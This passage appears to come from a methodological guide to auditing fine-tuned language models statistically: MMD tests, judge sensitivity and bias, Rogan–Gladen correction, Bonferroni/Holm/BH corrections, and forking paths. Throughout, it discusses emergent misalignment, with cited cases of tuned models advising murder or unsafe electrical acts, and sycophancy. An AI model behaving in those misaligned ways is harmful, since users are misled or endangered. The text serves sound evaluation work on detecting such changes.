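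Rauba and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with other models, and only two differed from it significantly. The rest were different models too, so the test either had too few answers to detect the differences or used an embedding that doesn't register them. They caution that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the models are the same. They also found that p-values and effect sizes can depend on the embedding model. An auditor should be especially careful with safety advice, where one "not" can reverse the meaning of a long answer without moving its embedding far.

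### Why a distance doesn't identify the change

Both tests reduce every difference between the models to a single number, so a large value could come from shorter answers, a new greeting or dangerous advice. In Gao and colleagues' data, differences in programming accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD between pairs of services. Some pairs had similarly low accuracy but a large MMD, because one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

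There is also little doubt that a tuned model's output distribution differs from its base model's. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate. After only 42 training steps, the MMD test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. A significant MMD result is therefore little evidence that fine-tuning harmed the model.

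The tests are more useful when there may be no difference to find, for example when checking whether two servers run the same model or whether a company has changed its model since last month. An auditor can also rank prompts by MMD to decide which answers to read first, but any pattern noticed this way needs a separate test on new answers.

### How a judge's errors change a measured shift

Testing for a named trait usually requires a judge. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the probability that it flags an answer that really is misaligned, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the probability that it passes a harmless one. If the true misalignment rate is $r$, the judge flags a share

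$$p = q_1 r + (1-q_0)(1-r) = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,r$$

of the answers. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the term $1-q_0$ cancels in the comparison:

$$p_t - p_b = (q_0+q_1-1)(r_t - r_b)$$

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$, called Youden's $J$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a poor judge can hide a real shift but can't create one.

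A good judge shrinks the measured difference between models only slightly. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that misbehave after seeing harmful examples in their prompts, checked its judge against human labels on 320 answers. Sensitivity was 0.851 and specificity 0.989, so $J$ is 0.84. With this judge, a true rise from 5% to 7% would appear as a rise of 1.7 points instead of 2, and the auditor would need roughly 40% more answers to detect it with the same power.

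These rates depend on which answers are checked. In a second set of 80 answers, which included borderline cases, a human confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged but found 20 more misaligned answers that it had missed. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three other judges also missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. One judge's safety filter often blocked it from scoring the misaligned answers. If an auditor drops such answers as missing data, the more misaligned model loses more of its worst answers and looks better than it is.

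### When the judge errs more on one model

A judge is more dangerous when its error rate differs between the models. Suppose neither model in the invented audit ever misbehaves, but fine-tuning has made the answers terse. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the base model's answers and 5% of the tuned model's, because short answers can seem careless. The auditor sees 40 flagged answers out of 2,000 for the base model and 100 out of 2,000 for the tuned model. This 3-point difference has a p-value below one in a million, even though the judge's errors cause all of it.

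In general, if $f = 1-q_0$ is the rate of false flags on each model, then

$$p_t - p_b = (f_t - f_b) + J_t r_t - J_b r_b$$

Collecting more answers doesn't shrink the first term, so it only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong result. A copy tuned on harmless, equally terse answers can reveal this kind of bias, which an identical-model control can't. An easier check is to instruct the base model to answer briefly and run the judge on those answers. If the share of flagged answers rises from 2% to 5%, style is the likely cause, though an auditor should read some of the brief answers to check that they didn't drop important warnings.

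*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a judge ranking two models in the wrong order. Two judges graded answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to one judge (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). That judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Judging answers to hard biology questions is probably more difficult than recognizing advice to rob a bank, so this is close to a worst case. But both judges also reported a significant difference on math questions, where they were much better at grading and the two models were nearly tied.

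### Blinding and repeated judging

The simplest precaution is to hide from the judge which model wrote each answer. The auditor removes model names and file names, mixes the answers in random order, and uses the same instructions for both models. Visible labels can strongly affect a judge. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studied judges that check whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Flipping the label that another system had given changed the judges' scores, and stronger judges' scores changed more. That task is very different from judging misalignment, but the same risk exists whenever an answer is labeled "tuned".

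Blinding can't hide style. Having another model rewrite all answers in one style would, but it might also soften the harmful parts.

Repeated judging reduces the noise from a judge that changes its verdict. If $h$ is the probability that the judge flags a particular answer, and the auditor judges each of $n$ independent answers $k$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(h) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[h(1-h)]}{k}\right)$$

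Suppose the judge always flags 5% of answers, flags another 10% with probability 0.3, and never flags the rest. Judging each answer five times instead of once lowers the variance of the estimated flag rate by about 23%, while doubling the number of answers halves it. Repeated judging makes sense when new answers cost much more than new verdicts, but five verdicts on one answer are still one observation, and repetition doesn't remove a judge's bias against terse answers.

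Domingues and colleagues reduce this noise without repetition. Their judges score each answer from 0 to 100, and they average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of taking the single number the judge writes. They also use two judges from different developers, compute the shift separately for each, and average the two shifts. One judge can then be stricter than the other without distorting the comparison, but a bias that both share remains.

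### Correcting the score with human labels

To measure the judge's error rates, the auditor has people label some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Solving the earlier equation for $r$ then gives a corrected rate, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

The labels have to come from both models. In the example with terse answers, an auditor who measured the judge only on base answers would use a specificity of 98% for both models. With a sensitivity of 85%, the correction would raise the false shift from 3 points to 3.6. The error also grew in Fiedler's biology test, where a correction calibrated on one model but applied to both changed the wrong result from −12.7 points to −33.

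The corrected rate also needs a wider interval, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance when people have labeled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ misaligned answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{\hat J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{\hat r^2\,\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\hat r)^2\,\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

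where $\hat J$ is the estimate of Youden's $J$.

In the invented audit, suppose the true rates are 5% and 7%, the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% on both models, and each model gives 2,000 answers. If the auditor calibrates separately for each model, the standard error of the corrected difference is:

| Harmless answers labeled, per model | Misaligned answers labeled, per model | Standard error of the difference |
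|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 50 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 200 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.3 points |
| Error rates known exactly | | 1.0 points |

(Treating answers to one prompt as independent makes all of these slightly optimistic.)

The true difference is only 2 points, so with 200 labeled harmless answers per model the auditor would usually miss it. Labeling more misaligned answers hardly helps, because most answers are harmless and even a small error in the false-flag rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set first, then adding labels where they shorten the interval most.

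When misalignment is this rare, the readers' time is better spent checking every answer the judge flags, which would be about 280 of the 4,000. This removes the false flags and leaves about 85 confirmed cases in the base model and 119 in the tuned model, a difference of 1.7 points with a standard error of about 0.7. Misaligned answers that the judge missed stay uncounted, but at low rates they distort the comparison much less than false flags do. If the judge caught 85% of cases in one model and 95% in the other, two models with equal rates of 5% would appear to differ by only half a point.

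Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human labels with a judge. Its estimate starts from the average of the human labels on a random subset and adjusts it by how much the judge's average on all the answers differs from its average on that subset:

$$\hat r = \bar Y_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate falls back on the human labels instead of becoming extreme. Fiedler found a version of this method the most reliable overall. In the biology test, it correctly found Gemma ahead but put its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8. For such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim and reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. This advice is sound, because choosing whichever correction gives the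 most pleasing estimate would add another source of false positives.

### Disputes over scoring emergent misalignment

Most studies of emergent misalignment use one very general judge prompt. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a common version. The judge rates each answer's alignment from 0, "completely misaligned with human values", to 100, and rates its coherence using a separate prompt. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

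*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* argues that rates from this method don't carry over from one judge to another. Its author took a published model tuned on risky financial advice, with a reported misalignment rate of about 21.5%, and drew 400 new answers. A later version of GPT-4o flagged 9.85% of them. The original judge was no longer available through the same service, so the drop could come from the new answers, the new judge or both. With only the judge changing, the open model GPT-OSS flagged 5.75% of the same 400 answers and Llama 3.1 8B flagged 0.50%. The author then labeled 100 answers by hand, mostly disagreements and borderline cases, and found that GPT-4o's flags were usually right but it missed some misaligned answers. The study covers one fine-tuned model and one human reader, as the author acknowledges, and it doesn't refute emergent misalignment.

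Judges can agree much more closely than this. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) had GPT-4o and two other recent commercial models score the same answers. The other two models' alignment scores each correlated at about 0.95 with GPT-4o's. On the yes-or-no classification, Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.90 for one and 0.76 for the other, which flagged fewer answers. Scores can correlate almost perfectly and still give different rates if many answers lie near the cutoff. The researchers also decided in advance to accept a new main judge only if its scores correlated at 0.9 or more with the old judge's and every comparison in one batch of experiments kept the same direction.

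The direction of a change seems to be more robust than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the cutoff from 20 to 40 on about 509,000 scored answers, and at every setting more than 96% of its 75 training runs kept the same direction of change. All the scores came from one judge, so this tests the cutoff and not the choice of judge. An auditor can therefore put some trust in a comparison where the same version of the same judge scored both models. Comparing today's tuned model with a base rate from someone else's paper is much riskier. A company can't withdraw a judge whose weights are already published, but Llama 3.1 8B flagged two of 400 answers, which shows that reproducibility isn't enough.

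Researchers also disagree about which answers should count as misaligned. In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary benign datasets and drew 15 answers to each of the 48 questions fixed in advance for the original study. Scoring with the standard judge prompt indicated emergent misalignment, but some answers seemed only to copy the style of the training data. A copy tuned on fiction answered a question about scuba diving with rambling, story-like prose, and one tuned on database queries answered people in code. Another, tuned on customer-support chats, assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which looks more like ignorance than malice. The researchers rewrote the judge prompt to describe the training data and exclude answers that merely carried over its content or style. Measured rates fell, but traces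 of misalignment remained on some kinds of questions, mainly after tuning on finance and fiction.

The stricter prompt is better for studying why the effects of narrow training spread, but it has two drawbacks for an audit. Telling the judge about the training data partly undoes the blinding, so the auditor should at least give the judge the same description when it scores the base model. The stricter prompt also excludes the advice about the outlet, which an auditor deciding whether to release the model should count because it could kill someone whatever its cause.

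Domingues and colleagues handle carry-over differently, by removing test questions from the same field as the training data. They don't report a behavior if fewer than 100 questions remain for it. Their judges also check for one named behavior at a time, such as deception or discrimination. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* proposes separate criteria for each question. For instance, a model asked what it would do as ruler of the world should lose points for crushing dissent but not simply for having policies.

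Scoring named behaviors also reveals changes that a general score misses. Averaged over Domingues and colleagues' eight models, tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but a discrimination score of 0.18 on their scale, where 0 means no change. Among pairs of tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The general rate tracked the average size of the change well, so it is a reasonable first measurement, but a model with a rate near zero may still have changed.

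Filtering for coherence can also distort the comparison. Domingues and colleagues compute misalignment only among coherent answers, and fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Suppose the same drop occurred in the invented audit, where every base answer was coherent and each model gave 100 misaligned answers. The base model's rate would be 100 out of 2,000, or 5%, and the tuned model's would be 100 out of 1,470, or 6.8%, even though users would see misaligned answers equally often. Dividing by all 2,000 answers avoids this, but a model could then look safer because more of its answers are gibberish. The auditor should report both rates and the share of incoherent answers. Even then, no coherence cutoff can determine whether a model that often gives barely coherent harmful answers is more misaligned than one that rarely gives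 clever, malicious ones.

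## Correcting for many prompts and many candidate differences

Once every answer has a score, the auditor can compare the models on each prompt and for each trait, and every comparison is another chance of a false positive. In the invented audit, imagine that a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 instead of marking it misaligned or not. The auditor compares the models' average ratings on each of the 200 prompts and reports every difference with a p-value below 0.05. If both models are copies of the same one, the auditor should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false positives and is almost certain (99.996%) to get at least one. (With yes-or-no marks, Fisher's exact test would give fewer.)

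Comparing the models' internals instead of their answers produces far more candidate differences. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that breaks two models' internal activity into features and looks for those that only one model has. A single comparison can find thousands of features, of which perhaps only a few matter for safety. If an auditor tested 3,000 features at the 5% level and none reflected a real difference, about 150 would look significant. Anthropic therefore treats the tool as a first screen. Its researchers check a promising feature by suppressing or amplifying it while the model runs to see whether the model's behavior changes.

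### Four corrections

Let $m$ be the number of tests, $\alpha$ the error rate the auditor will accept, and $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$ the p-values in increasing order.

With the Bonferroni correction for $m$ tests, we call a difference real if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of producing a false positive. At most $m$ of the null hypotheses are true, so the chance of any false positive among the tests (the family-wise error rate) is at most $\alpha$.

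Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never keeps fewer differences. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $\alpha/(m-2)$, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the method first reaches one of them, at least $m_0$ tests remain, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ p-values falls that low is at most $\alpha$. With 200 tests, Holm's method improves little on Bonferroni's, because after eight successes the threshold has risen only from 0.00025 to 0.00026.

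The Benjamini–Hochberg method (BH) controls the false discovery rate instead. The auditor finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and keeps the $k$ differences with the smallest p-values. A p-value above its own threshold can still pass if a later one meets its threshold. With two tests and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, BH keeps both because 0.04 is below 0.05, although 0.03 is above the first threshold of 0.025.

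The Benjamini–Yekutieli method (BY) works like BH but divides every threshold by $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m$. This sum is 2.93 for 10 tests and 5.88 for 200.

The following table applies all four at $\alpha = 0.05$ to ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
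| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
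| Differences kept | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

BH keeps more differences because it tolerates some false positives. With a threshold of 0.021, chance alone would put at most 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 p-values at or below it on average. Five p-values are at or below it, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.21/5, or 4.2%. Raising the threshold to 0.04 would increase the estimate to 0.4/6, or 6.7%, which is over the limit.

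The 5% limit applies to the average false share over many audits, so the share in any one list can be higher. If no difference is real, any non-empty list is 100% false, so BH must return an empty list at least 95% of the time to keep that average within 5%. On two identical models, BH therefore limits the chance of reporting any difference to 5%, as Bonferroni does.

### When tests share the same luck

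BH's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or if they are positively dependent in a technical sense, roughly that a low p-value on one test makes low p-values on the others more likely. Dependence arises when several tests use the same answers. Similar wording in two prompts doesn't make their tests dependent if the auditor draws fresh answers to each, because the sampling noise on one is then independent of the noise on the other.

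Tests can be dependent because groups of prompts overlap, for instance if some medical questions also belong to a group of questions from worried users. Traits can also be correlated. If the tuned model's answers happen to be short, they will probably also contain fewer caveats and fewer headings, so one chance difference will affect three tests. Comparisons are also dependent when an auditor compares several tuned models with the same batch of base answers. If that batch happens to contain few misaligned answers, every tuned model will look worse. With equal sample sizes and similar rates, the correlation between two such comparisons is about 0.5.

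Dependence between tests doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them come in clusters. Suppose an auditor compares two identical models on 200 trait descriptions, which are really 40 traits each worded in five equivalent ways. The auditor still expects 10 false positives, but they come in batches of five, and the chance of getting none is 13%, whereas it would be nearly zero if the tests were independent. An auditor who sees five significant results may therefore mistake one piece of evidence for five.

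When tests share models and questions, their false positives tend to occur together, which lowers the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive). Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. The family-wise error rate was 19.2%, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4.2%, slightly below the 5% target.

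Bonferroni, Holm and BY work under any kind of dependence. BH's false discovery rate could in theory rise to $\alpha$ times the BY sum, or 29% for 200 tests at $\alpha = 0.05$, but only under contrived dependence. BY protects against that case but loses a lot of power. *Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity* (2019) quotes a remark that BY "could be very conservative", but also notes that no smaller correction works for every form of dependence. BH is usually the sensible choice for an audit where the tests share base answers or measure related traits. Comparing several tuned models with each other requires more care. If model B has a lucky batch, it looks better against A while C looks worse against B, so the two comparisons are negatively correlated and BH's standard guarantee doesn't cover them.

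### Using the largest difference from each shuffle

Label shuffling can account for dependence among the tests without assuming what form it takes. The auditor shuffles the labels "base" and "tuned" within each prompt, keeping all of an answer's trait scores together, then recomputes every test statistic and records only the largest. After several thousand shuffles, these maxima show how large the largest difference tends to be by chance. Any result from the unshuffled data above their 95th percentile is significant, with a family-wise error rate of about 5%. The statistics need a common scale, such as standard errors, or most of the maxima will come from the noisiest trait.

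If 200 traits are 40 distinct traits in five versions each, the largest test statistic behaves like the largest from 40 tests. To keep the familywise error rate at 5%, each trait then needs a p-value of about 0.0013, instead of the 0.00025 that Bonferroni requires for 200 tests. The guarantee on the error rate is exact if the unaffected traits, taken together, have the same distribution in both models.

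Shuffling also helps when counts are small. Fisher's test with Bonferroni needs a split at least as extreme as nine misaligned answers to none. If both models misbehave 5% of the time, only about 1.5% of 200-prompt audits contain a gap of five or more, so the threshold from shuffling is typically five. Real changes on some prompts widen the shuffled gaps. If fine-tuning raised the rate from 5% to 55% on eight prompts, the threshold would rise to six or seven, but the auditor would still flag roughly 20% to 40% of those prompts, compared with under 2% using Bonferroni.

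### Choosing the family of tests

The result of every correction depends on which tests the auditor groups together. BH keeps five of the ten p-values in the table. If the same ten came from an audit with 190 other tests, whose p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, BH would keep none of the ten.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) fine-tuned small models to stop changing their answers to agree with the user. They treated all 166 reported tests, from 26 training runs, as one family because the false discovery rate describes the whole set of comparisons a paper reports. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, 77 tests remained significant, with p-values up to 0.0228. The expected number of false positives among them is about four at most. They also argue that positive dependence is plausible, because tests within a run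 share questions and a base model.

*HistoAtlas* (2026), an atlas of tumor images, takes the opposite approach. Its survival analyses treat each combination of cancer type, outcome and statistical adjustment as a separate family of 38 tests and apply the BH correction within each family. It argues that pooling unrelated analyses would be too conservative. It stores the family and the number of tests with every corrected p-value so that readers can check the correction. The risk is that errors accumulate across families. If 20 independent families contain no real effects and each has a 5% chance of a false discovery, the chance of at least one false discovery across them is 64%.

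Using a single BH family can also concentrate false positives among the tests that matter most. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests of formatting, all showing obvious real changes, and 100 tests of harmful behavior, where nothing has changed. In one family, the 100 formatting discoveries raise the BH threshold to about 0.026, so the auditor should expect two or three false positives among the harm tests. The overall false discovery rate would be only 2.5%, but every reported harm would be false. If the harm tests had their own family, BH would report one or more harms at most 5% of the time.

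An auditor should therefore group tests by the conclusion they support. Style tests and safety tests belong in separate families because readers will use their results differently. If several families inform one decision, the auditor can divide the 5% error rate among them. The auditor has to choose the grouping before seeing the results, since regrouping afterwards can make almost any favored finding look significant.

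An auditor looking for harm also needs tests that can detect a change for the worse. Mytsyk and colleagues tested only for improvement, which suits a paper proposing a remedy. In one run, the model changed its answers under user pressure 24 percentage points more often after training, but their tests could not identify this increase as significant.

### Testing the whole bank before single prompts

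When the question is only whether anything changed, a single overall test can replace many separate tests and needs no correction. Mandujano Reyes recommends this for comparing several models, such as a base model and its tuned versions, on one set of questions. The method first tests whether all the models could have the same average score, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. Only if that test is significant does it compare pairs, with a correction. On six real models, the overall test gave a p-value of 0.0005. Of the five pairs that looked significant before correction, three stayed significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under a different but equally reasonable statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033, so the result for that pair is undecided.

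Pairwise comparisons between models still need a correction after a significant overall test. If one of six models is much worse than the rest, the overall test will nearly always be significant, but that gives no protection against false differences among the other five. An auditor who only wants to compare five tuned models with their base can plan just those five tests instead of testing all 15 pairs.

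The same approach works for prompts. The auditor can divide the bank into, say, 10 subject groups of 20 prompts and test the whole bank first, then the groups, then single prompts within the significant groups. One rule gives each set of prompts a threshold of $\alpha$ times its share of the bank, which is 0.05 for the whole bank, 0.005 for each group and 0.00025 for each prompt. The largest sets with no real change never overlap, so their thresholds add up to at most 0.05. The auditor can make a false claim about a smaller set only after making one about the largest such set that contains it, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%.

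The gain comes mostly from testing groups. If the eight prompts where fine-tuning raised the rate from 5% to 55% are all questions about money and belong to one group, that group's average rises by 20 points with a standard error of 3, and the auditor will almost certainly detect the change. Testing each prompt separately with a Bonferroni correction would detect each of the eight less than 2% of the time. If the eight are spread over eight groups, the test of the whole bank will detect a change about four times in five, but the group tests will rarely locate it.

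An overall test based on the average can miss changes that cancel out. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models inside several kinds of scaffold, meaning software that manages a model's work on a task. One scaffold split each question into parts and merged the answers. On the same questions about sycophancy, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 percentage points lower on safety and Llama 4 score 18.8 points higher. Fine-tuning can likewise raise a model's scores on some prompts and lower them on others. An overall test that adds up the squares of the shifts counts both rises and falls. If the main concern is a severe change on one prompt, it makes sense to reserve part of the 5% false-positive rate for testing single prompts, whether or not the overall result is significant.

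### Choices that nobody counts as tests

An auditor can run one test and still have a multiple-comparisons problem if different data would have led to a different test. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. A correction can account for these choices of test only if someone has written them down.

The measured misalignment rate can depend on the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. *Position* rescored the same answers from a model tuned on legal data and found a rate of 26.87% when only ratings below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.00% when ratings of exactly 30 also counted. The difference disappeared with probability-weighted ratings, which Domingues and colleagues also use, because a weighted average almost never falls exactly on 30. For a model tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, changing both the judge and the cutoff moved the rate from 3.7% to 12.9%.

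The rule for discarding answers can have similar effects. *Conditional misalignment* normally drops answers with a coherence rating of 50 or below, but one of its variants uses a cutoff of 99. The paper also drops answers that are mostly code in some experiments and recipes in another. There are good reasons for each rule, but an auditor who could pick among them after seeing the results would have several chances of finding an effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests a statistic chosen before the run and reports the coherent-only rate beside it, because discarding incoherent answers can distort the result.

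Testing each model saved during training, called a checkpoint, adds another comparison. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) calls a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, which means at least five out of 72. A checkpoint with a true rate of 1.4%, which the paper gives as the noise floor, would exceed that threshold by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Across 50 independent tests of such checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 16%. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score causes the opposite error, because it makes the model look better than it is. In one run, Mytsyk and colleagues picked a checkpoint by hand instead of following their selection rule, and they mark the affected results in their tables.

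Scoring choices can change a study's conclusions. Gringras used a language model to judge refusals and found that a keyword-based classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The study's plan lists 29 choices that a researcher could have made differently. To see how much they mattered, Gringras used specification-curve analysis, which repeats an analysis under different combinations of choices. The main analysis covered 18 combinations and a broader exploratory one covered 384. Domingues and colleagues similarly checked how their ranking of models changed across 15 combinations of coherence and misalignment cutoffs.

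Label shuffling can correct for picking the most striking combination if the auditor lists all 15. For each shuffle, the auditor computes the result under every combination and records the largest. Comparing the largest result from the real labels with these maxima gives a p-value that accounts for the search over 15 analyses.

Pre-registration removes the choice of analysis by fixing it in a dated public record before anyone collects the data. For an audit, the record should include the prompts, decoding settings, judge and its instructions, cutoffs (including how to treat values exactly at the cutoff), exclusions, checkpoint, families of tests, number of tests, and corrections. If an agent searching for differences keeps adding tests, the auditor needs other tools, such as e-values, which measure evidence in a way that allows for added tests.

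A registered plan can still contain a mistake. Gringras registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, later realized that it measured factual recall, and had to add a new benchmark. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that two of its numbers were computed correctly but were not the right ones for the question being asked. Outside readers noticed this in near-final drafts, and the paper recommends planning for such a reader. Correcting for multiple comparisons can also miss this kind of mistake. One of the significant reductions in sycophancy that Mytsyk and colleagues report came from a model that had started giving the same answer to every question. The model passed the test because it never changed its answer under pressure, but they flag the result as a failure.

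### The forking-paths criticism of emergent misalignment

In comments on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up by Turner, Soligo and colleagues to the original study, a reader called peter johnson 1 argued that the eight hand-picked questions and other choices make the effect look much larger than it is. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell from 20% on those questions to 5.7% on the pre-registered ones, barely above the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. Some tests also asked for answers in a Python-like format, which made them resemble the training data. The open model Qwen 32B reached only 4% to 6%, both in the original study and in the follow-up's replication.

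*Model Organisms* obtained much higher rates, up to 40%, by training on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. The commenter objected that this made the training data more like the test, since both now consisted of people asking for advice in English. In the commenter's view, the evidence shows weak generalization from code to conversation and strong generalization only between kinds of advice. The researchers replied that the dispute is largely about what counts as broad. They consider it a large jump for a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin to advise someone to murder her husband.

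The criticism is right that the 20% figure doesn't describe questions in general. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) does better by running both sets, with 100 answers to each question.

The criticism is a much weaker argument against the effect itself. Nobody chose the 48 pre-registered questions by looking at the answers, and Schreiber and Goldstein still found a gap on them between models tuned on insecure and secure code. The comparison with the jailbroken model raises the separate question of whether insecure code does anything that other safety-weakening training doesn't. Later replications also used other data and questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls the effect robust after inducing it more consistently with new datasets. It also notes that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the original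 result, which makes it hard to argue that the researchers found only what they expected.

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 3,202 items taken from established benchmarks, so selection of the original questions can't explain the large gap they found between harmful and harmless training. But the size of the effect varied greatly between models. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1, one model averaged 0.565 and another, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.001. They suggest that their training method may have reached too little of that model's unusual architecture. The evidence that emergent misalignment exists is strong, but no single percentage describes how common it is.

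### Matching the correction to the decision

For screening, BH is the best default, and a false discovery rate of 10% or even 20% is reasonable. At 10%, it would keep six of the ten p-values in the worked example. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that BH is common in exploratory work for this reason. A false lead requires the auditor to collect some extra answers for a later test on held-out data, while a real change that the screen discards may never be tested again.

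A public claim that fine-tuning made a model deceptive calls for stricter control of false positives, because the whole finding could be a single false positive. The auditor should choose a small set of behaviors before testing and use Holm or the largest-difference method to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With eight planned tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.00625, which is far easier to meet than the 0.00025 for 200 prompts.

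Release decisions are harder because a strict correction can cause developers to miss a harmful change. Suppose the invented audit covers eight behaviors, with 2,000 answers per model for each, and fine-tuning raised the rate of one harmful behavior from 5% to 7%. An uncorrected test would detect the rise about 76% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for eight tests would lower that to 47%. A developer who blocks a release only after a significant corrected result would therefore release the model more than half the time.

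It is safer to require evidence that no behavior has risen by more than a tolerable amount, such as 2 percentage points. The model passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below that limit for all eight behaviors. No correction is necessary because the model must pass on every behavior, and if one has risen too much, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing on that one. Averaging the behaviors into a single score would be simpler, but Gringras advises against using one for release decisions. In that study, the 95% interval for the composite score's reliability ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the score was useful.

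This stricter rule makes harmless models more likely to fail. If every true rate stays at 5% and the eight tests are independent, a model would fail at least one test about 59% of the time with 2,000 answers per behavior, but only about 8% of the time with about 3,700 answers per behavior from each model.

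## Testing differences proposed by a language model

Correcting for multiple tests requires a count of the tests. An auditor who compares two models on fixed prompts and fixed traits has that count. But when a language model reads a batch of answers from each model and describes how they differ, the count is unknown, because the description covers only the most noticeable of many possible differences.

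Suppose the two models are identical and the language model reads 20 answers from each. The answers vary in 100 unrelated ways, such as whether they mention a price or open with a question, and each trait appears in 30% of answers. For one trait chosen in advance, the gap between the two batches has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{20}} \approx 0.145$$

or 14.5 percentage points. But the largest of the 100 gaps in the tuned copy's direction averages about 36 points. A typical case is a trait that appears in nine of the tuned copy's 20 answers and two of the base copy's. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.031, and in about nine such audits out of ten, at least one of the 100 traits falls below 0.05.

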